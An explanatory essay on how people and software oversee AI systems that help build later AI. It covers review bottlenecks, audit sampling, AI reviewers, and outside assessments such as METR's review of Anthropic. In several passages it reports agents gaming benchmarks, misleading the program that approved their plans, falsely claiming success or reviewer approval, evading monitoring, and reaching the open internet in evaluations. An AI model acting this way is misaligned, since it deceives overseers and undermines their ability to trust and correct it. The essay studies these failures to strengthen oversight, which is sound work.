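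A follow-up in August 2026 was more successful. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. When they optimised only one, the results did not generalise.

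The experiment also made the agents' work easier to check. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. One program compared the paper with the code, and another looked for forbidden data. A separate evaluator ran the tests. These checks let people see what an agent had intended and kept it from inventing a convincing explanation afterwards.

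A review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, gave the final confirmation of each case, so it may have missed some cheating.

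The best methods also beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts at each problem, which inflates it somewhat. The paper interprets the findings as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

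Wen and colleagues say that checking these results took far less time than producing the ideas would have. They warn that this may change, because agents that optimise only for a score could eventually produce methods that people cannot understand. A reviewer could then still reproduce the score, but might be unable to tell whether the method depends on something absent in real use.

### Promotion into a training run or a release

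A correct result may still not be ready to use. The amount of evidence needed depends on how many people or later models a mistake would affect, and on whether anyone can undo it.

AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code shows why the standard should rise at this point. During the search, software compared each version with the original on random inputs. This discards bad candidates quickly but can miss rare faults. If a version fails on one input in 5,000, a check on 1,000 random inputs has an 82% chance of missing the fault. Human experts therefore examined the final version, the only one they had to check, and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

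Hardware needs even more care than software, because a company can't fix a design in chips it has already made. AlphaEvolve's circuit change had to pass thorough verification, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. AlphaEvolve wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, so they could read it. The change was also modest, and other design tools later found the same saving independently.

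AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing these chips. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a very "counterintuitive" circuit that still went into the next generation. A designer's intuition is a poor guide to such a circuit, so the formal checks matter more. The designer still has to decide whether those checks cover everything the chip must do.

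A change to a model's training is also hard to reverse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a case close to the one that matters most for improvement loops, in which one frontier model helps train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. The released model, with Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples.

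An automatic gate might treat 65% as nearly good enough, even though the score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimising against. That audit covered only ten kinds of behaviour. The researchers say that they did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further training, and that the result does not apply directly to a model's overall alignment. A person deciding whether to replace part of the normal safety training would also have to ask what else that training achieves, which comparing these two scores cannot show.

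Promotion is also when separate improvements are combined. A new data filter and a faster training method may each pass their own tests but interact badly. Automatic tests on the combined system can catch any effect they measure. Someone with the authority to reject changes still has to decide whether a small gain justifies adding another change to an expensive run, or whether the change can wait for better evidence. Otherwise, every change that passes its tests will go in.

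### Behaviour after release, and rollback

Real use is the final test, and it includes conditions the developers did not think of. Google first evaluated AlphaEvolve's machine-ranking formula in a simulator, using past workloads. After introducing the formula across its data centres, Google measured the effect again and confirmed the simulator's result. The 0.7% of computing resources recovered was therefore measured in real use, which makes it stronger evidence than most claims about AI-designed improvements.

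Automatic monitoring works well for problems like this, where the aim is a quantity that the system already records. It also detects crashes, and models are increasingly able to find the cause. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days.

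Some failures are harder to notice than a crash. If a new bug-fixing harness produces repairs that work but are confusing to read, it won't trigger an alert. The first sign may be complaints from maintainers several weeks later, and someone has to recognise that these complaints have a common cause. Chen, Wen and Kirchner name unknown and rare failures as one of the main risks of automating safety research, because agents have nothing to optimise against until a benchmark exists. User reports can fill some of these gaps if people investigate them and turn them into tests. The researchers suggest that a tool could eventually build a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure.

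Once someone has found a problem, they have to decide how much to undo. Suppose version 20 is running when users discover that version 12 introduced a fault. Going back to version 11 would also remove the eight changes made since version 12, some of which may be valuable. Removing only the faulty change would create a combination that nobody has tested. If the system's output has become training data for a new model, restoring an old harness will not remove the fault's effects from that model. Software can restore any version the developer has kept, but choosing between these options requires judging how serious the fault is and who would lose from each remedy.

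If nobody makes that choice, the loop continues from the faulty version, and the fault becomes harder to repair with each round. People should also revisit the first stage after release, because what they learn may show that the original metric left out something important.

### Whether models can take over these judgements

Much of the case for human checks rests on people having better judgement about research than models do, and that advantage may not last. When Anthropic compared next steps at moments where the researcher had taken a detour, the best model of April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In the same comparison at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

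The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If a share d of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model's suggestion is better in a share

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of cases. This exceeds one half only if d is above about 68%. It would be surprising if experienced researchers were wrong that often, so on these figures a company would probably lose by always following the model. The calculation is crude, because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves. It also counts how often a suggestion is better and ignores how much better it is. A model that prevented a few very costly detours could be useful even if most of its other suggestions were worse, as long as a person could tell which ones to follow.

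Anthropic replies to sceptics that most progress in AI comes from many small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that these steps need little inspired judgement. Models may also acquire research taste in time, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. The April experiment suggested that agents can partly make up for poor taste by trying more ideas.

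The August study supports this for problems that have a good metric. The researchers started 30 runs with an idea from a human expert and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups performed about equally well. Human advice about which method to try first apparently added nothing the agents could not find for themselves.

In all of these studies, however, people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as success, so none of the results measures how well a model chooses a goal. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to shift from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting them. People would then make fewer kinds of decisions, but each decision would direct much more automated work.

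Line-by-line review of proposed changes seems most likely to be automated first. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer, benchmarks such as FrontierCode encode some of human maintainers' standards, and developers can compare the reviewer's verdicts with bugs that appear later. Repeating experiments, searching records for cheating and diagnosing faults after release should follow soon. Models can also take over much of the search for broken tests and bad data, but recognising a shortcut will still require knowing what the task is for.

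Choosing goals and approving major releases will probably stay with people longest. These decisions are rare and feedback on them is slow, so a developer will have little evidence of whether a model makes them well. They are also the decisions for which a company most needs a person to be accountable. Handing the earlier stages to models makes these later checks more important. If models from one family propose a change, review the code and assess the experiment, they may all miss the same error, and the person approving the release may be the first independent reviewer to see it.

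## How much people can review

The person who approves a release can review it independently only if they have time to examine it. AI has made writing code and running experiments much faster, but people still read at the same speed.

### Why review limits the speed of a loop

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect of speeding up only part of a process. Let r be the share of the original time that goes on review, and let everything else become k times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

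1 / (r + (1 − r)/k).

Suppose one turn of the bug-fixing loop used to take 100 hours, including ten hours of review. If AI makes the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.8 hours. The whole turn then takes 11.8 hours, so it is about 8.5 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the ten hours of review would remain, so the loop could never be more than ten times faster.

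Review now makes up 85% of the turn, so it is the obvious thing to cut. Developers gain more by reviewing less as the models get faster. Before automation, cutting review from ten hours to two would have saved 8% of the total time. After automation, the same cut shortens the turn from 11.8 hours to 3.8 and raises the overall speed-up from 8.5 times to about 26 times.

The law assumes that the other work has to wait for the review. Agents can start on the next change while an engineer reads the last one, but they are then building on unreviewed work, and a rejection may mean redoing several later changes. Starting early also doesn't reduce the hours of reading. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merge eight times as much code as before. An engineer who used to review code for four hours a week would need 32 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. With only four hours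 available, the engineer could give each change an eighth as much time.

Anthropic writes that human code review has become "a new bottleneck" inside the company. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that reviewers skimmed many proposed changes instead of reading them closely, and that only 16% received substantive comments. The pressure extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion saved code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

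Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many of them build tools to monitor the agents instead. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each fix would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks, which is far less than four years but still a long time to spend checking one task.

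Some evidence suggests that this bottleneck isn't yet holding AI development back. According to Lorica, METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. METR estimates that progress is now 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the company may still be far from any limit on its pace. But a company can also raise that limit by reviewing less, so fast progress isn't evidence that its review is adequate.

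### What a small sample can show

Anthropic mostly relies on software to monitor its internal agents. 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's figures, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on its most-used platform in August 2026. Automatic monitors covered all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. At that rate, a billion actions would produce 20,000 blocks. Because people can review only a tiny part of this activity, how they choose cases matters a great deal.

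The simplest method is to choose at random. If a fault occurs in a share p of cases, a reviewer who reads n random cases has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| How often the fault occurs | Random cases to read | Time at ten minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
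| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

These numbers are correct only if the reviewer recognises the fault every time. A reviewer who misses it half the time has to read twice as many cases.

Some serious problems are common enough to find this way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. A team whose agents misbehaved at these rates would probably discover it by reading 150 random transcripts.

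Other problems are far too rare for people to find reliably by reading a random sample. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search that identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. If those evaluations had produced 4,000 transcripts in total, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 2.5% chance of including one. Reading all 481 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take people about 80 million hours.

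If a reviewer checks n random cases and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n. After fifty clean cases, faults could still occur in up to about 6% of cases.

Random audits are better at estimating how common a fault is than at finding a particular bad change. An engineer who reads a random 5% of accepted changes may learn that the bug-fixing agent often writes poor code. But the engineer has only a 5% chance of reading any given change, so the audit is a weak defence against a single change that disables a safeguard, especially if 50 later changes build on it.

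### Ranking cases by risk

The alternative is to have software score every case so that people can review the most suspicious first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find users who misuse Claude. After each response, Claude assesses the conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

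In a million conversations, 100 of them serious, software with those rates would flag 94 of the serious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A team that reads 50 random conversations a week would find a serious one about every four years. If it chose its 50 at random from the flagged conversations, it would find one about every two weeks. If the priority scores ranked the serious cases at the top, the team would find nearly all 94 within two weeks.

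However, the team would never see the other six, no matter how carefully it read. The real number of misses could also be higher, because the 94% measures agreement with another model and so doesn't count any kind of misuse that both models overlook. The method does seem to add information, since it revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

A sensible reviewer would spend most of the time on high-ranked cases and some on random ones, including cases the software considers safe. The random cases can reveal a large failure of the ranking but not a small one. Even if 3,000 random unflagged conversations included no serious cases, there could still be almost 1,000 in a million such conversations.

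Random selection also prevents a proposer in an improvement loop from predicting which changes will be reviewed. If changes are selected by risk score, the proposer may learn which kinds score low. Training makes this problem worse if the model loses reward whenever a monitor flags it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes adapting a monitor for training environments to avoid encouraging the model to evade it.

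### How well people judge AI's work

Choosing the right cases for review achieves little if reviewers approve them without checking carefully. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself. The low rate at which people catch dangerous commands is more worrying. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Unless, discusses numbers that Anthropic published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. People therefore missed about 86% of dangerous commands,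 which is their β in the terms used for gates.

Permission requests are probably close to the worst case for human review, because they interrupt people in the middle of other work. An engineer who sits down to read a change to a training system should do much better.

Experts also defer to AI on decisions that are supposed to be theirs. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Since the choice was random, the analysts can't have agreed simply because the agent had picked the better option. With two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time, so 86% agreement would mean that roughly 72%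 were following its lead.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since judgement calls often have more than one reasonable answer. But the result weakens the case for counting the expert's approval as separate evidence. It also suggests that mistakes may not cancel out across many reviewers, because if every reviewer at a company works with the same model, a bias in that model can push all their decisions in the same direction.

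AI can also influence what reviewers look for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reviews written by a language model redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor issues but not a greater number of serious ones, and they did not finish sooner or feel more confident.

Early mistakes can spread. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small change to the wrong bug report. If the change's author accepts the link without checking, other agents may summarise the change incorrectly and assign it to reviewers with the wrong expertise. Those reviewers could miss the problem even if they work carefully.

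*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that reviewers can also trust AI too little and may then reject useful changes despite good evidence for them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers say about reviewing, links scepticism to deeper and more effective reviews that take longer. Programmers complain that AI-written code comes with no explanation of why it was written that way and no author to ask. Some expect human review to become "performative" if the amount of code keeps growing. These findings are based on opinions, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how reviewers turn such concerns into decisions.

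A developer can test its own reviewers by planting known faults in the work they receive, rather than relying only on general studies. If they find 12 of 20, they are probably missing a substantial share of similar real faults. The test also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, because they know some of the work contains faults.

### AI reviewers

An automated reviewer can read every change and doesn't get tired. After Anthropic introduced one, the share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case Anthropic describes, the reviewer flagged a change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem. In another company's software, the reviewer found that an older bug next to the code under review was silently wiping a store of encryption keys.

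Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. People had already missed all of these bugs, so the estimate is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to human ones. It is weak evidence for replacing human reviewers, because it doesn't show whether the AI would catch the bugs that people catch.

An AI reviewer added alongside human reviewers can end up replacing them. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reports that people at Anthropic now skim most changes for design problems and assume that the code works. Suppose people used to catch 40% of bugs and the AI reviewer catches 33%. If both look for bugs and their mistakes are independent, they catch about 60% together. If the people stop looking, the total falls to 33%, less than the 40% they caught alone.

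Using more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. O'Reilly describes five to ten agents working in parallel on each change. If five reviewers each catch a third of bugs independently, only 13% of bugs get past all of them. But if the reviewers share a model that cannot recognise half of all bugs and catches two thirds of the rest, each still catches a third, while five together miss just over 50%. Even a hundred would miss at least 50%.

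Such blind spots are hard to notice from the reviewers' results. One way to estimate the total number of bugs is to compare what two reviewers find. If the first finds 30, the second finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the bugs the first one found. It presumably found about half of all bugs, which suggests a total of 40. The two lists contain 35 different bugs, so about five should remain. If there are another 20 bugs that neither reviewer can recognise, the lists and the estimate stay the same, even though about 25 bugs remain.

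The risk is greatest when the reviewer and the author are copies of one model. A reviewer from another model family should help somewhat, though it may still share some of the author's errors. Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more. For example, it could run the code without seeing the author's explanation. The gate should also get the verdict directly from the reviewer, because some of the agents in Zhang's study of coding sessions falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work.

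### Proofs that leave less to read

Formal proofs save attention in a different way, because people don't have to read what a proof checker has checked. Until recently, writing the proofs took far more human effort than it saved. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

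Suppose a library has 20,000 lines of code, and the statement of what has been proved about it takes 100. A reviewer who trusts the checker can read those 100 lines and the definitions they rely on, and skip the rest. But those lines need a much closer reading than ordinary code, because any mistake in them undermines the whole guarantee.

People can also easily forget that "verified" may refer to a narrow guarantee. One of the October proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it does not show that the programs produce the right answers.

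A model that misunderstands what a library is for may write the wrong code and a specification that matches it, just as it may write matching tests. A person therefore has to compare the specification with the library's purpose, preferably before reading the model's explanation.

In an improvement loop, proofs are most useful for conditions that must hold after every change. A developer might prove that nothing the bug-fixing agent can edit affects the files that score it. People would check that statement once and reuse it for thousands of changes.

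### Slower and batched releases

Developers can also pause work until human review catches up. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built the monitor for them. Most of this training has since resumed, but some environments remain paused until people have reviewed them. Pausing only the riskiest work delays much less work than slowing everything down, if the developer can tell which work is riskiest.

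Pausing the loop lets reviewers clear a backlog but doesn't remove its cause. If a loop produces 120 changes a week and people can review 100, the backlog grows by 20 a week. Reviewers could clear a backlog of 500 changes during a five-week pause, but it would build up again within 25 weeks of restarting the loop. To keep up permanently, the developer has to slow the loop, add reviewers or decide that some changes don't need human review.

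Batching means releasing several changes together. This reduces the work done once per release, such as running a full set of safety tests and meeting to approve the results, but not the amount of code to read. A batch is also more likely to fail than a single change. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a batch of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

When a test can detect the fault, the developer can split the batch in half, test each half, and continue with the half that fails, which isolates one bad change out of 20 in four or five steps. The method breaks down if the fault comes from two changes interacting, or if later changes depend on the bad one. It also helps little with problems that only people notice, such as repairs that are confusing to read, because users see the combined effect of all 20 changes.

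Competition makes any delay harder to sustain. Anthropic thinks more time to deal with AI's effects would probably be good, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

### Whether to hand review over to AI

Some researchers want people to remain part of the work permanently. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster argue that developers should build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments, instead of aiming for autonomous self-improvement. They want both people and AI to get better at research this way, and they expect it to be faster and safer.

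Collaboration of this kind would address one of the main complaints about reviewing AI-written code, which is that reviewers have to reconstruct the purpose of a change. People who helped to plan the change already know why it looks the way it does. But taking part also uses human time, so Amdahl's law applies to it as it does to review, and a competitor that leaves people out may move faster. Collaboration also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The analysts who adopted their agent's preferred option 86% of the time were collaborating with it throughout.

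The case for automating review rests on results like the one for dangerous commands, where the automated check caught 89% and people caught 13.6%. If the two make independent mistakes, together they catch 90.5%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points over the check alone. If the check already catches everything the person does, the gain is zero. People could close the remaining gap of 11 points only if they were unusually good at spotting what the software misses. Unless the overlap between what the two catch is unusually small, the hours people spend on approvals would achieve more elsewhere. Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in its coding tool.

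This argument is convincing for faults that people can define and test for. Dangerous commands are one such category, which is why anyone could calculate a catch rate. The argument is much weaker for faults nobody has thought of, and for a proposer that has learned what the reviewer overlooks. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. If the reviewers come from the same line of models, their standards could shift too.

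It is easier to justify handing AI the review of individual changes than the job of checking the AI reviewers. Checking the reviewers also takes far fewer human hours than reviewing the changes themselves. With 300 planted faults, a developer can estimate a catch rate of 89% to within about 3.5 percentage points, whether the reviewer goes on to read a thousand changes or a billion. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new reviewer, because one model's results are poor evidence of how its successor will perform. Planted faults only cover problems that people already know how to create, so people would still need to read a random sample of real changes to look for others.

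## Checks by people outside the developer

A developer that plants faults to test its reviewers is still checking its own work. The reviewers are outside the improvement loop, because the proposer doesn't control what they look for, but they work for the company that wants the loop to succeed. They usually rely on the same data and evaluation code as the colleagues whose results they check. They also work to the deadline for the next release and may own shares whose value depends on that release.

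Suppose three engineers rerun the tests on a new version of the bug-fixing harness. If the evaluation code counts crashed tests as passes, all three will get the same wrong score. An engineer who becomes suspicious the day before the launch also has to persuade colleagues to delay it. An outsider who writes new tests avoids the shared error and has no stake in the launch date.

Outsiders could find the AI CUDA Engineer's error because Sakana had published the kernels. Most results are harder to check because outsiders often lack the code, data or computing power. An attempt at replication without them may start a dispute rather than settle the question.

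### Google's chip floorplanning method

The longest such argument about AI-designed improvements is about chip layout. A floorplan sets the positions of a chip's large components, called macros, which are mostly blocks of memory. Software then arranges the much smaller logic cells around them. A poor floorplan makes the wires longer, which slows the chip and wastes power.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google used reinforcement learning to train a model that places macros one at a time. Once the layout was complete, the model received the reward

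R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density),

where λ and γ are weights. This is a proxy score. The true aims are speed, power use and area, which take far longer to calculate. The researchers trained the model on earlier chip blocks before giving it new ones. They reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts on every key measure, and that the experts needed months. Google used the method on its next TPU, so an AI system was helping to improve the hardware that trains later AI systems.

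The first challenge came from a group of Google researchers, whose paper *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* argued that older methods did better when given similar computing power. Google refused to approve the paper for publication, saying it didn't meet the company's standards. In 2022 Google dismissed the researcher who had led the work, and said the dismissal was for cause. Whoever was right about the science, the episode shows how hard it is for staff to independently criticize a result their employer has announced.

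*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, is the most thorough outside check of Google's chip-placement method. Google had released some of its code, and the group rebuilt the missing parts. They compared the result with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. The older methods did better in most comparisons. The group also found that the reward was a poor guide to a chip's final quality. Google's code started from a rough placement made by commercial software, which the Nature paper had not mentioned. Kahng had written a favourable commentary for Nature when that paper appeared, and the commentary was retracted in 2023.

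Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), arguing that the paper's comparisons were too weak and too selectively reported to support its claims. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They mainly objected that Cheng and colleagues had not trained the model on other chips first, although learning from experience was the point of the method. The replication also used one-twentieth as many processes to gather training experience and half as many GPUs, stopped some training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. Google said that leaving out the commercial starting placement made no difference to its results.

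These objections are substantial, but Google was partly responsible for the missing pre-training. When the San Diego group did its work, Google had released neither its pre-trained model nor the TPU designs used to train it. Google published a pre-trained model in September 2024. Nature had attached a warning to the paper in 2023, and that same September it removed the warning after a second review and published an addendum.

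Google has since reported using the method for 25 blocks of its Trillium chip, with wires 6.2% shorter than in its experts' layouts. This is good evidence that the method works well enough for real chips, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives given equal effort. Google chose the blocks and the human comparison, and wire length is one of the things the model is trained to reduce. Whether the method beats the alternatives is still disputed, because outsiders can't rerun the original comparison while the TPU designs remain secret.

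### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't rerun a company's entire research programme, but the company can give them access to its internal work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders with access can see the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions.

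The main outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models.

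METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

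With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the baseline.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Lorica adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

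Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to argue, so access to them made a real difference to the conclusion about whether progress had sped up.

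Readers of the public version, however, can't check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might reach a different conclusion. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which is very important for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

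A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR had to trust that the data it received were complete, because it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's staff didn't share Anthropic's incentives or deadlines, but they depended on the company's data, so their work is closer to an expert audit than to an independent replication. It is also unclear which answer suited Anthropic, since fast progress might please investors before a stock-market listing but alarm regulators.

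### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

The estimate matters partly because Anthropic has tied commitments to it. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still its newest version in early December, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

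Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of 9², or 81 times, in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' algorithmic progress in one.

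Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to estimate how much more research work is needed to speed up discovery. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3², or nine, times as much research work. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement may be a coincidence, because such self-reports are unreliable and the equal weights are an assumption.

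METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's published judgements about automated research. The first judgement, in a February 2026 risk report, was that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

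The second review concerned an August 2026 report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

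Both descriptions are consistent with 1.97, but a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a number further from the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

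*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its position within days of that review. In an amended prospectus for investors, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. On November 10 it said in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The November 9 and 10 statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

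Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks the threshold had already been crossed by the time the assessment appeared. The published measurement can't settle this because its interval, 1.5 to 2.8, extends well below and well above two. More access would narrow some of the uncertainty, but someone would still have to estimate what progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

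In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders need an agreed standard to verify or audit safety claims, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may have learned to do well on the alignment benchmarks themselves, in which case confirming its scores would not show that it is aligned. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that researchers can develop standards, which conflicts directly with redactions meant to keep information from competitors.

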